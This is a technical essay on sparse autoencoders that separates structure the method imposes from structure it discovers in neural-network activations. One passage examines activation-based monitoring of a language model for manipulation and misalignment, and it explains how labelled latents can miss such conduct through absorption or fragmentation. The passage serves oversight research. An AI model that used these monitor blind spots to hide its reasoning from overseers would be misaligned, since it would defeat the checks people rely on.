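# Telling discovered structure from imposed structure in dictionary learning on neural networks

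## What a learned dictionary is and why it needs assumptions

Dictionary learning methods rebuild a signal from a few parts chosen from a large stock, called the dictionary, which they learn from examples. Researchers applied these methods to natural images in the 1990s and more recently to neural networks, where the signal is the list of numbers a network computes partway through its work. Researchers hope each part will match something a person can name, such as "bird" or "text in French". The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal numbers from a handful of active units.

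The learned dictionary often looks tidy: few parts are active on any input, general parts seem to sit above specific ones, and unrelated parts lie at right angles. The network itself may not be organized this way. Every method of this kind needs a prior, an assumption about the form of the answer that its designers build into the architecture, the penalty or the training procedure, and some priors produce tidiness on their own.

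### Activations, directions and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input, such as one token (a word or a piece of one). In a mid-sized language model it has a few thousand entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture of activations that most work on SAEs takes for granted. A feature is a variable that the model itself represents, and each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If feature i has the value fᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the activation is a weighted sum:

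x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The values fᵢ can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the input; only the last step, from values to activation, has to be a plain sum. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other. A network can still represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of every active feature that overlaps with it.

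Sparsity, meaning that most features are inactive on most inputs, limits the errors that arise when features share dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features that share a single dimension. The features point in opposite directions, so x = f₁ − f₂, and neither value is ever negative. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers f₁ from x and f₂ from −x. Both results are correct unless the two features are active together, which happens on one in 10,000 inputs if each is independently active on 1% of them. A purely linear readout does much worse, leaving at least half the variance of each feature unexplained.

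Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were active less often, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. They wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, single neurons will often respond to mixtures of unrelated things, and separating the features will require a method that can find more directions than there are dimensions.

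### The sparse autoencoder

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give essentially the following as the standard SAE. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here W, D, b and c are learned numbers and σ is a function that switches units off. Each entry of z is the activation level of one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's decoder direction. The columns together are the dictionary. A latent is an attempt to recover a feature, and the two words should stay apart, since the attempt can fail. There are usually several times as many latents as dimensions. Training minimises the average over many activations of

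‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how badly the reconstruction misses. The second adds up the sizes of the latents' activation levels and charges λ for each unit. What researchers would like to charge for is L0, the average number of latents active per input, but a count has zero slope almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. SAE designers have found several ways to keep the count low:

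- **ReLU** sets every negative encoder output to zero, so a latent is either off or positive. By itself it puts no limit on how many are on.
- **The L1 penalty** is the λ term above. It drives weak activations to zero and also shrinks the ones that survive.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest encoder outputs on each input and zeroes the rest.
- **BatchTopK** keeps the Bk largest outputs across a batch of B inputs, so k is an average and a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
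- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes outputs above it unchanged and zeroes those below.

For one latent with true coefficient a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the latent's value is always too low. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this shrinkage because they don't change the values they keep.

Training usually holds every column of D at length 1. Without that constraint, an SAE could halve all its activation levels and double the length of its decoder columns, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or which latents are on.

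### Why the activations do not settle the answer

That rescaling trick is one case of a general freedom. Leave the constant terms aside and suppose that an SAE rebuilds every activation perfectly, so that x = Dz. Take any invertible square matrix R with one row per latent. Then

x = Dz = (DR)(R⁻¹z)

so DR is a second dictionary, with codes R⁻¹z, and it rebuilds every activation exactly as well as the first. The unit-length constraint rules out matrices R that only stretch. It does nothing about rotations.

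For example, a two-dimensional layer might have activation (1, 0) on every singular noun and (0, 1) on every plural noun. One dictionary could use the two axes as its directions. Another could use the axes rotated by 45 degrees, which are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

| Input | Activation | Code with the axes | Code with the rotated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
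| Plural noun | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly, and the sum of squared coefficients is 1 in every case. But the axes use one active unit per input, while the rotated directions use two. The L1 penalty is also lower for the axes in this example, at 1 compared with 1.41. So a method that prefers few active units returns the axes.

In the rotated dictionary, the first latent is on for every noun, and the second is negative for singular nouns and positive for plural ones. These latents represent "noun" and "grammatical number", which a linguist might well prefer to "singular noun" and "plural noun". If the network's later layers read only the signed number direction, the rotated dictionary is closer to the features the model uses, and the sparse one has split a single variable in two. The activations are the same either way, and people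 can name both sets of latents, so neither fact can be used to choose between the dictionaries. An SAE with ReLU is further biased toward the sparse dictionary, because it cannot output the −0.71 and would need a third latent to express the rotated one.

When there are more latents than dimensions, the same activation can have more than one code, even if the dictionary is fixed. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. They sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active has the same activation as an input with none, and no decoder can distinguish the two.

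The problem would remain even with perfect knowledge of the network's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can multiply a word embedding by any invertible matrix M, multiply the weights that read it by M⁻¹, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. Neurons are an exception, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately and a rotation would change what it computes. This gives some support to researchers who have recently returned to studying neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition, and estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report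 that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, though they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers with labelled examples. Cammarata's claim is a working hypothesis from preliminary audits, and his percentage depends on what counts as a single job. If he is right, though, much of the case for learning a dictionary disappears.

A sparsity mechanism does not by itself guarantee a unique dictionary. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) put ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU into one framework and ask which solutions have zero reconstruction loss. The only requirement is that encoding and decoding preserve each true feature's direction. When there are more latents than features, many dictionaries meet this requirement. In one synthetic experiment, the loss was near zero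 even though none of the learned directions matched a true one. Their analysis uses an approximate loss that assumes features appear one at a time. Real inputs are harder because dozens of features are active together.

Training can also stop short of the best solution. In the two-dimensional setting above, Tang and colleagues describe an SAE with one latent that responds equally to both features and a second that never fires. Its reconstruction is poor, but adjusting only the decoder does not improve it, nor does adjusting only the encoder while the same units stay active. A researcher who found the first latent in practice might report that the network represents a single blended concept.

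The difficulty is older than SAEs. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues (2019) studied disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate factors behind a set of data without labels. They proved that if independent factors generate the data through some unrestricted function, then infinitely many other sets of independent factors, each a thorough mixture of the originals, generate the same data distribution. The proof again uses a rotation. It stretches each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotates the resulting round cloud, which looks the same from every angle, and then undoes the stretching. They concluded that unsupervised disentanglement needs assumptions about both the model and the data.

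This theorem does not strictly apply to an SAE, because an SAE assumes that the decoder is linear and that the codes are sparse, so they concentrate along the feature directions rather than spreading evenly in all directions. These assumptions exempt the SAE only to the extent that they hold in the network.

### When the answer is unique

Classical sparse coding theory establishes how strong the assumptions must be. In the easier version of the problem, the dictionary D is known and only the codes are missing. If two codes, each with at most k active units, give the same activation, then their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and D maps it to zero. So if every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent, the difference must be zero and the code is unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states this condition as spark(D) > 2k, where spark(D) is the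 smallest number of columns of D that are linearly dependent.

Computing the spark is NP-hard, so people fall back on the coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between two different unit-length columns. A sufficient condition is (2k − 1)μ < 1. (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* prints k − 1 in place of 2k − 1, which is too weak. The three directions at 120 degrees pass that version for k = 2, yet the first two together give the same activation as −1 times the third.)

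This test is hard to pass in practice. A single pair of latents with a dot product of 1/3 fails it for k = 2, and large dictionaries commonly contain near-duplicates. Even in an ideal dictionary with many more than 4,096 latents in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap cannot fall much below 1/64, so the guarantee stops at about 32 active latents. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range of k for TopK SAEs. A dictionary that fails the test may still have unambiguous codes. A stronger property, restricted isometry, guarantees recovery with far more active latents. Shi and colleagues explain that the number of dimensions needed then grows only in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor. Random dictionaries tend to have this property. Whether learned ones do is poorly understood, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which adds that an SAE's simple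 one-step encoder may miss the right code even where a unique one exists.

An SAE has to find the dictionary itself, which is the harder problem, and the positive results are narrow. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof by Cui and colleagues that SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive dot product. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can meet the second condition. SAEs for the middle and late layers of language models typically have 4 to 16 latents per dimension, so their users assume many more features per dimension than the theorem covers. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* reports that a TopK SAE's dictionary is unique up to reordering and rescaling when sparsity is exact and reconstruction error is zero, but SAEs trained on real language models always leave some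 error.

Researchers can obtain uniqueness by adding information or changing the network. Tang and colleagues fix some latents to directions they already know, which improves recovery of the rest. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while forcing the decoder directions towards right angles. This makes the codes unique, but they describe a model altered to suit the method. For an ordinary SAE on an ordinary model, different random seeds give different latents, and Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present them as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

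### Imposed and discovered structure

A learned dictionary depends partly on the method's prior, so a pattern in it may not come from the network. A pattern is imposed if the method would have produced it even from activations that lacked it, and discovered otherwise. The same finding can be either, depending on the method, so the first step is to establish how the method treats the property in question.

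Some properties are guaranteed by construction. The loss favours others, so training pushes towards them without forcing them. The rest are left free, meaning that neither the architecture nor the loss refers to them.

| Finding | ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent corresponds to one straight direction | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| At most k latents are active on any input | Favoured | Guaranteed |
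| A general latent is silent where a more specific one fires | Favoured | Favoured |
| Removing a latent changes the model's answers as its label predicts | Left free | Left free |

If a dictionary learning method guarantees a property, finding that property is not evidence about the network. A TopK SAE with k = 32 has at most 32 active latents per input, whether its inputs are a language model's activations or random noise. Likewise, listing the directions an SAE returned does not confirm that features are directions, because an SAE always returns directions.

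A favoured property can be evidence, but only by comparison. In feature absorption, the third row, Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that stays off on the token "short" because a latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. One latent is then active instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the network does with first letters. Learning anything from such a pattern requires a null control, which is the same analysis run on data, a model or a grouping with the claimed structure removed. The evidence is the amount by which the real result exceeds the control.

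The best evidence comes from properties that the method does not constrain, because it was not designed to produce them. These properties still need careful interpretation, since a pattern may come entirely from the text the network was reading rather than from what the network learned.

This matters for safety because AI companies now draw conclusions about a model's conduct from named latents. In the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports on analyses of the model's internals, including monitoring of activations on training transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, describes an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, with latents labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", among others, and a procedure that flags transcripts where a latent reaches its 99th percentile. If that percentile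 comes from the same pool of transcripts, about one in a hundred gets flagged however the model behaved, so only what reviewers find in the flagged transcripts is informative. It is harder to justify taking reassurance from an inactive "manipulation" latent, because the dictionary may have divided manipulation among narrower latents that nobody labelled, or absorption may have switched the general one off in the cases that matter. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models and towards uses such as monitoring for misalignment that a model never puts into words. In those cases, reviewers can't use the model's written reasoning to catch a mislabelled or missing latent.

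## Listing what the encoder assumes about concepts

Checking a claim about a learned dictionary starts with listing what the method can and cannot output. Much of that list follows from the encoder, the part of an SAE that determines which latents are on. Two SAEs with the same training data and equally good reconstructions can return different latents because their encoders switch latents on over differently shaped regions of the activation space.

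### The encoder as a projection

An encoder computes a score for each latent, v = Wx + b, and then applies a nonlinearity σ. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the common nonlinearities are projections or simple combinations of them. A projection replaces v with the nearest point in some allowed set S:

σ(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries, and for TopK, only those with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU adds a shifted ReLU to a step function, which is a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones. If the scores are (0.9, 0.5, −0.5), ReLU returns (0.9, 0.5, 0) and TopK with k = 1 returns (0.9, 0, 0).

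Training an SAE then becomes a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another:

minimise Σ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z) over D, W and b,

where z is the point in S nearest to Wx + b

Here R is the sparsity penalty. The first line alone is classical sparse coding, where z can be whichever code best suits each activation. The second line restricts z to codes that the encoder can compute in one pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the resulting shortfall as an amortization gap, which is zero only if the encoder can return the best sparse code for every activation.

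The restriction seems to damage the dictionary too. In synthetic tests, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with an iterative solver but kept the dictionaries. The solver still did worse with these dictionaries than with one it had learned itself. So a researcher can't remove an encoder's assumptions after training by computing better codes.

All the sets above exclude negative activation levels, so the signed "grammatical number" variable in the noun example needed an extra latent. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an encoder that keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, so that one latent can represent both signs.

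### Receptive fields

A latent's receptive field is the set of activations on which it fires. If each latent is supposed to fire on one concept and nothing else, its receptive field has to include that concept's activations and exclude all others. The encoder limits the shapes that receptive fields can take, so expecting this of every latent assumes that the network's concepts fit those shapes.

A ReLU latent is on when w·x + b > 0, so the inputs that turn it on form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU's threshold shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. Both types therefore assume linear separability, meaning that for each concept, some flat boundary separates it from all the others.

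A TopK latent is on when its score is positive and among the k highest. Multiplying x by any positive number multiplies every score in Wx by the same number and keeps their ranking, so the same latents are on everywhere along a ray from the origin. Each latent's receptive field is a union of pyramids with their tips at the origin, or at the bias vector if the encoder subtracts one from x first. Adding a separate bias to each latent's score breaks this exact scaling. TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle, because two concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances activate the same latents.

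TopK also assumes that all concepts have the same dimensionality. A concept whose activations vary in d independent ways generally needs about d active latents for a good reconstruction, but TopK uses k latents on every input. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents on some inputs than on others.

Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that real networks violate both kinds of assumption. Some recurrent networks store information in the magnitude of an activation as well as its direction. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, while other concepts seem to need only one dimension.

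The assumptions to list are those of the encoder that produced the reported codes, which may differ from the one used in training. BatchTopK selects latents by competition across a batch during training, but *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes converting the trained SAE to JumpReLU with a single global threshold. After this conversion, each latent's receptive field is a half-space.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

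Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on data that ranged from points in a plane to the activations of an image model. They scored latents with F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that fall on the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's points that activate the latent).

The planar dataset had six round clusters, each standing for a concept, placed every 60 degrees and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so a half-space that covers an inner cluster must also cover at least one outer cluster. Its precision is then about a half at best, which limits F1 to about two thirds. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did rather poorly on both. All the SAEs ended with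 similar reconstruction error, so a researcher who looked only at the error would have missed the difference.

One test of dimensionality used five synthetic clusters in 128 dimensions. The clusters had equal total variance but varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 independent directions. TopK used the same number of latents, k, on each cluster, and its error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of latents to the cluster, and their error stayed below 20% almost throughout.

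These two results mostly confirm the geometry, since a half-space has a flat boundary however the encoder is trained. The experiments on trained networks are better evidence of whether the problem arises in practice. Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar and treated parts of speech as the concepts. TopK needed a different k for each part of speech, and the F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. On DINOv2, an image model, the F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU also varied across ten classes of photographs.

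In both cases the researchers chose mutually exclusive concepts, since a word has one part of speech and a photograph has one class label. The image SAEs had only 200 latents, far fewer than usual, for activations of 768 dimensions. A low F1 also doesn't show that an SAE has lost a concept, because several latents together may identify a concept that no single latent does. The experiments are evidence against interpreting latents one at a time.

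### Whether SpaDE escapes the problem

Hindupur and colleagues then built an encoder, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), for the two properties that the others neglect. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and its score depends on how close the input is to that point:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², −λ‖x − w₂‖², …)

In this formula, λ is a learned scale that controls how sparse the code is. Sparsemax is the projection onto vectors with no negative entries whose entries add up to 1. It turns the earlier scores (0.9, 0.5, −0.5) into (0.7, 0.3, 0). The number of nonzero entries can vary from input to input, which accommodates concepts of unequal dimensionality. When m latents are active, they are the ones whose squared distance from the input is less than the average over those m plus 1/(λm). Each latent's receptive field is therefore a patch around its prototype and can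 fit a cluster that no flat boundary isolates. A penalty on each latent's activation, weighted by its squared distance from the input, pulls active prototypes towards the data.

SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer clusters, on parts of speech, and on four of the ten image classes. With one choice of settings, its number of active latents matched the dimension of the clusters almost exactly. For the grammar test, Hindupur and colleagues reused SpaDE's settings from the toy data but searched for the best settings for the other SAEs, so tuning does not explain SpaDE's lead.

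The choice of data might favor SpaDE. Its distance-based encoder assumes round, well-separated clusters, and mutually exclusive labels suit it because it divides a fixed total among its latents. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that SpaDE assumes concepts are separated by Euclidean distance, and they don't present it as the best sparse autoencoder for every purpose.

SpaDE's activation levels always add up to 1, so at least one latent fires on every input. This constraint matters more when concepts can occur together, because the latents for two fully present concepts must split that total. Suppose a model represents the language and topic of a text by adding one vector for each. With 10 languages and 100 topics, a dictionary of directions needs 110 latents, while one that represents each text by nearby points needs up to 1,000, one for each combination, such as "French text about birds".

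Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. If two concepts occupy orthogonal subspaces and the second always contributes a vector of length at least δ, then any prototype within ε of the combined data is at least δ − ε from the first concept's own activations. *Projecting Assumptions* contains a counterargument, a theorem that any data from ordinary sparse coding can be rescaled and written in SpaDE's form with one extra decoder column at zero. But the theorem concerns what the decoder can express, whereas SpaDE's encoder and penalty both favour prototypes close to the whole input, which pushes training towards combinations of concepts. When Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 0.62 of the variance, while every direction-based SAE they list explained at least 0.84.

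The measure of distance is also a choice. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a network trained on the board game Othello, uses SpaDE alongside a variant that scores prototypes by cosine similarity. The variant ignores an activation's length, which SpaDE used to separate inner from outer clusters when angle was not enough. SpaDE replaces the assumptions of linear separability and equal dimensionality with an assumption about distance, which is reasonable for exclusive categories but poorly suited to concepts that add together.

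### Concepts that are not single directions

An SAE whose latents are single directions needs several latents to represent a concept whose activations form a curve or curved surface (a manifold).

Bhalla and colleagues looked for such shapes at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B by varying one quantity in a fixed prompt, such as the date, the temperature or the code for a colour. Days of the week formed a circle and years a helix. They also moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" group towards "Thursday", and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This intervention is stronger evidence than the shapes alone, because prompts that differ in only one respect are likely to produce some low-dimensional shape whether or not the model uses it.

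Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on the same layer and measured how many latents it took to rebuild each shape. Ideally, a small fixed group would be enough, with at most one latent per dimension of the shape's subspace. This standard is slightly too strict for an SAE, since a circle centred on zero lies in a plane but needs three non-negative latents. But the excess was larger than that, and reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions because many partly redundant latents each covered a stretch of the curve. The researchers call this dilution. In shattering, by contrast, the latents divide a shape into nearly separate pieces. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the final digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade.

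The sparsity penalty alone can cause this fragmentation. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Four latents pointing along the positive and negative axes are enough in principle to reconstruct every point. But a point midway between two of them needs activations that add up to 1.41, while a latent pointing directly at it would need only 1. With 8 evenly spaced latents the highest total is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Adding latents therefore keeps lowering the loss even though the circle has no separate parts, and in the experiment the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents.

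A researcher who sees only the latents might report that the network divides the circle into categories. Splitting the circle across many latents may also leave fewer for other features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents. The most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as it received more latents, and the SAE found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues also found that when the toy points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape and the loss levelled off early. They left open whether real networks behave this way. The localized latents in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that at least some fragmentation occurs there, but they don't show that it crowds out rarer features.

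Bhalla and colleagues also plotted which latent was most active at points around the days-of-the-week circle. The circle was present in the activations, but the encoder determined how it was divided. TopK produced angular sectors, while the SAE with an L1 penalty produced straight cuts. Researchers can partly correct for this by grouping latents that fire together. This recovered known shapes for temperature and colour, but Bhalla and colleagues consider it a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

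### Independence across time

An SAE processes one token's activation at a time, and its loss is a sum over tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, spell out what this implies by reading the sparsity penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior probability. A sum of penalties then becomes a product of probabilities:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

Each factor of the prior involves one token, and all the factors have the same form, so the codes at different positions are independent and follow the same distribution. Shuffling a document's activations would therefore not change the loss. The prior also implies the same expected number of active latents at the start of a document as 500 tokens in.

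In the two language models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, rose with position in the text. It stayed nearly constant in artificial data built to have the same statistics at every position. The activations of the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation. Some of this is expected because 500 vectors span a sizeable part of a space with a few thousand dimensions, but the real activations clearly had more structure than the artificial data.

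This prior is weaker than it sounds because it allows codes to be correlated, and neighbouring codes often will be, since each activation already carries information from earlier tokens. The loss doesn't reward a latent for staying on through a whole passage. TopK imposes a stricter constraint by fixing the number of active latents at k. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations near some point vary in more than k independent ways, an SAE with low error must switch to different latents near that point, so the codes change abruptly even though the activations change smoothly.

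Temporal Feature Analysis is an alternative to standard SAEs that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse part that is new. It reconstructed activations from Gemma-2-2B about as well as standard SAEs did. Its predictable part was closer than the SAE codes to the slowly changing half of the activations, scoring 0.75 against 0.35 to 0.37 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities. When the codes for a story were clustered, SAE codes grouped tokens mainly by which word they were, while the predictable codes grouped them by event.

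The new method is also biased toward the slow, smooth codes it finds, because it builds the predictable part as a weighted average over earlier tokens, and such an average changes slowly on almost any text. Those codes are therefore weak evidence about the model. The match with event boundaries is better evidence, because the method doesn't fix where the boundaries fall. The most direct support comes from an intervention in which Lubana and colleagues fed the model long random walks on an arbitrary graph of words, then replaced the last token's representation with that of another word in the graph. With the predictable codes, the model's next-word predictions shifted as the graph implied for 4 of 9 words, but this never worked with the other codes.

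Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that Temporal Feature Analysis still assumes the new part is independent over time. The right assumption may also depend on the layer. About 81% of the way through a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated, and they suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit such late layers better.

### A worksheet

The table below covers three kinds of encoder. To add another method, a researcher would create a new column and, before looking at any latents, mark each entry as guaranteed, favoured or left free.

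| Question | ReLU or JumpReLU | TopK | SpaDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an activation level be negative? | No | No | No |
| Where does one latent fire? | On one side of a flat boundary | In pyramids with a common tip | On a patch around its prototype |
| How many latents are on? | Varies by input | At most k | Varies, at least one |
| Which latents can be on together? | Any whose half-spaces overlap | Up to k with the top scores | Those with prototypes at similar distances |
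| Must activation levels add up to a fixed total? | No | No | Yes, to 1 |
| What does a latent stand for? | A direction | A direction | A point |
| Does the loss relate one token to another? | No | No | No |
| Does the encoder share weights with the decoder, and does it have a bias? | Check the code | Check the code | Check the code |

The details in the last row can also produce a pattern. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) show in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that if an encoder reuses the decoder's unit-length directions and has no bias, training pushes the directions of latents that fire together towards right angles. Adding a bias or separate encoder weights weakens this effect.

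## Checking what sparsity can create by itself

The loss of an ordinary SAE has no term for relationships between concepts. It can still change how concepts appear to be organized, because the lowest-loss way to reconstruct an activation is often not to list the features in it.

### Absorption, worked through

Suppose a model represents a parent feature, "animal", on 10% of tokens and a child feature, "bird", on 2%, and the child appears only when the parent does. Each feature has the value 1 when present, and their directions, w₁ for the parent and w₂ for the child, are orthogonal unit vectors. The activation is then w₁ on 8% of tokens, w₁ + w₂ on 2%, and zero on the rest.

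A faithful dictionary has one latent per feature. An absorbed dictionary keeps the parent's direction but points the second latent halfway between the parent and child directions, along (w₁ + w₂)/√2. At an activation of √2, the second latent reconstructs a bird token by itself, so the parent latent can stay off.

| | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the parent latent on | 10% | 8% |
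| Tokens with the child latent on | 2% | 2% |
| Average active latents per token (L0) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| L1 cost on a bird token | 2 | √2, about 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Activation coverage | 100% | 0% |
| Cosine between the decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |

Activation coverage is the share of inputs activating the child latent that also activate the parent latent, so it is a natural statistic for finding hierarchies. Every bird token here is an animal token, but the absorbed code gives a coverage of zero. A researcher would see two mutually exclusive categories and miss a real hierarchy because of the sparsity prior.

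A one-pass ReLU encoder can produce this code. If the parent latent's encoder direction is w₁ − w₂, its score is 1 on an animal token without a bird and 0 on a bird token. No other dictionary of unit-length directions can rebuild these activations with a smaller sum of latent levels. That sum is always at least the length of the activation vector, which is 1 for a non-bird animal token and √2 for a bird token, and the absorbed code reaches this minimum on both.

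Training can also reach absorption gradually. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, let the child latent take over a fraction α of the parent's part. In the example, the L1 cost of a bird token is then

(1 − α) + √(1 + α²)

This is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at α = 0.5 and 1.41 at α = 1, so the penalty falls as absorption increases. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, and it gains only from full absorption, because that frees one of the k places for another feature.

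Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced the effect in a toy model with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made a single change so that the second feature, still present on 5% of inputs, fired only when the first did. The first latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the second latent's direction became the sum of both features. The SAE still recovered the two features that stayed independent.

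Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's value varied across inputs, the parent latent fell from 1.00 to 0.22 on one input with the child present, and to zero on another where the parent was weaker. Coverage counts the first input as overlap but not the second, so it can take almost any value for the same hierarchy. It is safer to report how strongly the parent latent fires with and without the child.

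### The first-letter task

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues studied the first letter of a word, because it has a checkable answer and covers many specific cases. They prompted the language model Gemma-2-2B to name first letters and, for each letter, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations. They then compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and found that no latent matched the probes.

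The S latent mentioned earlier, which stays off on "short", comes from this study. It is at layer 3 and has an F1 of 0.81. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, but the latent fired so strongly that it supplied about as much of the S direction as the S latent normally does. Switching it off lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average of the others, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. Switching off the "short" latent no longer mattered once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from it. This is good evidence that the model was still using "starts with S" on a token where the S latent was off.

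Their absorption rate extends this check to all letters:

1. Find the latents that best detect a letter, allowing more than one if the letter has split.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these latents are off.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer on those tokens.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the top latent leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
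5. Divide the count by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

Shi and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and the highest average rates were about 0.35.

These rates could be off in either direction. The metric misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's role, so it undercounts. But the researchers set its thresholds by hand, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated its false positives. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token position. Spelling may also be unusually prone to absorption, since every letter has thousands of token-specific children. The result establishes that absorption is common in real SAEs, but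 the rate of 0.35 for letters can't be assumed to hold for a concept like deception.

### Composed latents

Absorption starts from a real relation between two features, but sparsity can also produce a combined concept from unrelated features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) credit an earlier post by Till with the usual example, an SAE that learns a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle".

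Suppose each of the two features is present on 20% of inputs, independently, so that 4% of inputs have both. With one latent per feature, the average L0 is 0.40. If a third latent represents the combination, the first two can switch off whenever it fires, which lowers L0 to 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36 while keeping the reconstruction perfect.

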